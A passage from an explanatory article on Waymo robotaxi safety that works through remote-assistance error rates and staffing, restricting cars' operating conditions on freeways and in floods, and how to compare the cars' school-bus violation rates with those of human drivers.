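A car that drives on after every such "No" would illegally pass the bus in about one case in 12, even though its agents are 99 percent accurate. It could instead wait, look again or ask another agent. A second "No" would cut the chance of an illegal pass to about 0.1 percent if the agents made their mistakes independently, but their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent if both were looking at the same blurred picture.

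Asking an agent for help can also make a good system worse. If the car alone would wrongly drive on in one encounter out of 1,000, and agents are wrong in one out of 100, following their answer every time would produce ten times as many errors. Help is useful mainly when the car is unsure and the agent is likely to see something it has missed. Testers therefore have to measure agents' accuracy on the questions cars actually send, which may be much harder than questions about randomly chosen street scenes.

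The agents' answers also depend on how many questions they receive. Suppose 3,000 cars each send a question every 20 minutes, and an agent needs 30 seconds to answer each one. On average, 75 agents are busy. If a power cut makes every car send a question every two minutes, the company needs 750. Testing one car with one attentive agent would not reveal the delays and hurried answers that such a surge might cause.

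This makes the added remote assistance in the June freeway remedy harder to evaluate. A car stopped at a school bus can safely wait for a better answer, but a car travelling at 65 miles per hour through a construction zone covers about 290 metres in ten seconds, so its software has to slow it down safely before any advice arrives.

### Narrowing the operating conditions

A developer that can't quickly repair a fault can narrow the operational design domain, which means keeping its cars away from the situations that trigger the fault. Waymo did this for floods and more than once for freeways. This is a legitimate remedy and often the fastest, but the company then has to show that its cars won't encounter a flooded road, for example, instead of showing that they can handle one.

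Weather controls work only if the hazard is known in advance. Suppose they keep the cars away from 90 percent of flooded fast roads. The number of dangerous encounters falls by a factor of ten, but a car that does meet a flood behaves as before. If new software then handled 90 percent of the remaining floods, only 1 percent of the original dangerous encounters would be left. This assumes that the floods missing from the forecasts are no harder to recognise than the others. Both measures could fail if a sudden flood occurred at night in an unmapped dip.

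Waymo responded to the freeway cases first with a narrow restriction and then with a broad one. After April, it kept using freeways but tried to improve its handling of known closures, which required up-to-date information about every set of cones. After November, it took its cars off freeways altogether, which only required knowing which roads are freeways. Koopman argues that tactical restrictions "are hard to pull off in practice" because nobody can track every hazard in real time. That seems right for roadworks, where workers may move a closure during the night.

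A broad restriction moves trips from freeways to ordinary streets, which have more intersections and pedestrians, and the trips may take longer. Waymo's crash record on such streets is good, so the restriction may well be worthwhile, but it replaces one set of risks with another.

### Better than human drivers?

Waymo says its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do, and this could be true. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. According to Waymo's recall report, its safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses improperly, but the report gives neither that rate nor Waymo's.

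A count of violations means little without the number of stopped buses the cars encountered. The 12 citations came within about seven weeks. If Waymos met 1,000 stopped school buses in that time, the citation rate was 1.2 percent, but it was 0.012 percent if they met 100,000. The counts also vary with the definition. Waymo listed 12 citations that it linked to one fault, while the Austin schools documented 19 violations.

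The absence of collisions is also weak evidence. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. If none of these 25 violations led to a collision, the 95 percent upper limit on the chance of one is still about 11 percent per violation, which would be an unacceptable risk to a child.

Publicity affects which cases become known. NHTSA's first school bus investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists "Media Reports" as what prompted it. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record cars passing its stop arms. A district without such cameras would probably report fewer violations, even if the cars behaved the same way. Waymo also operates in many cities where bystanders can film its cars with their phones, so its failures are more likely to be recorded than those of a small fleet.

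A violation rate would be much easier to measure than a death rate. Suppose human drivers wrongly passed one stopped school bus in 1,000. By the 3/R rule, 3,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95 percent confidence that the robotaxis do better, and a fleet of 3,000 cars might have that many in a week or two of term. Waymo could publish these figures. But the cars' logs could omit any bus whose signals the software failed to recognise, so somebody would have to check the logs against footage from the cameras on the buses.
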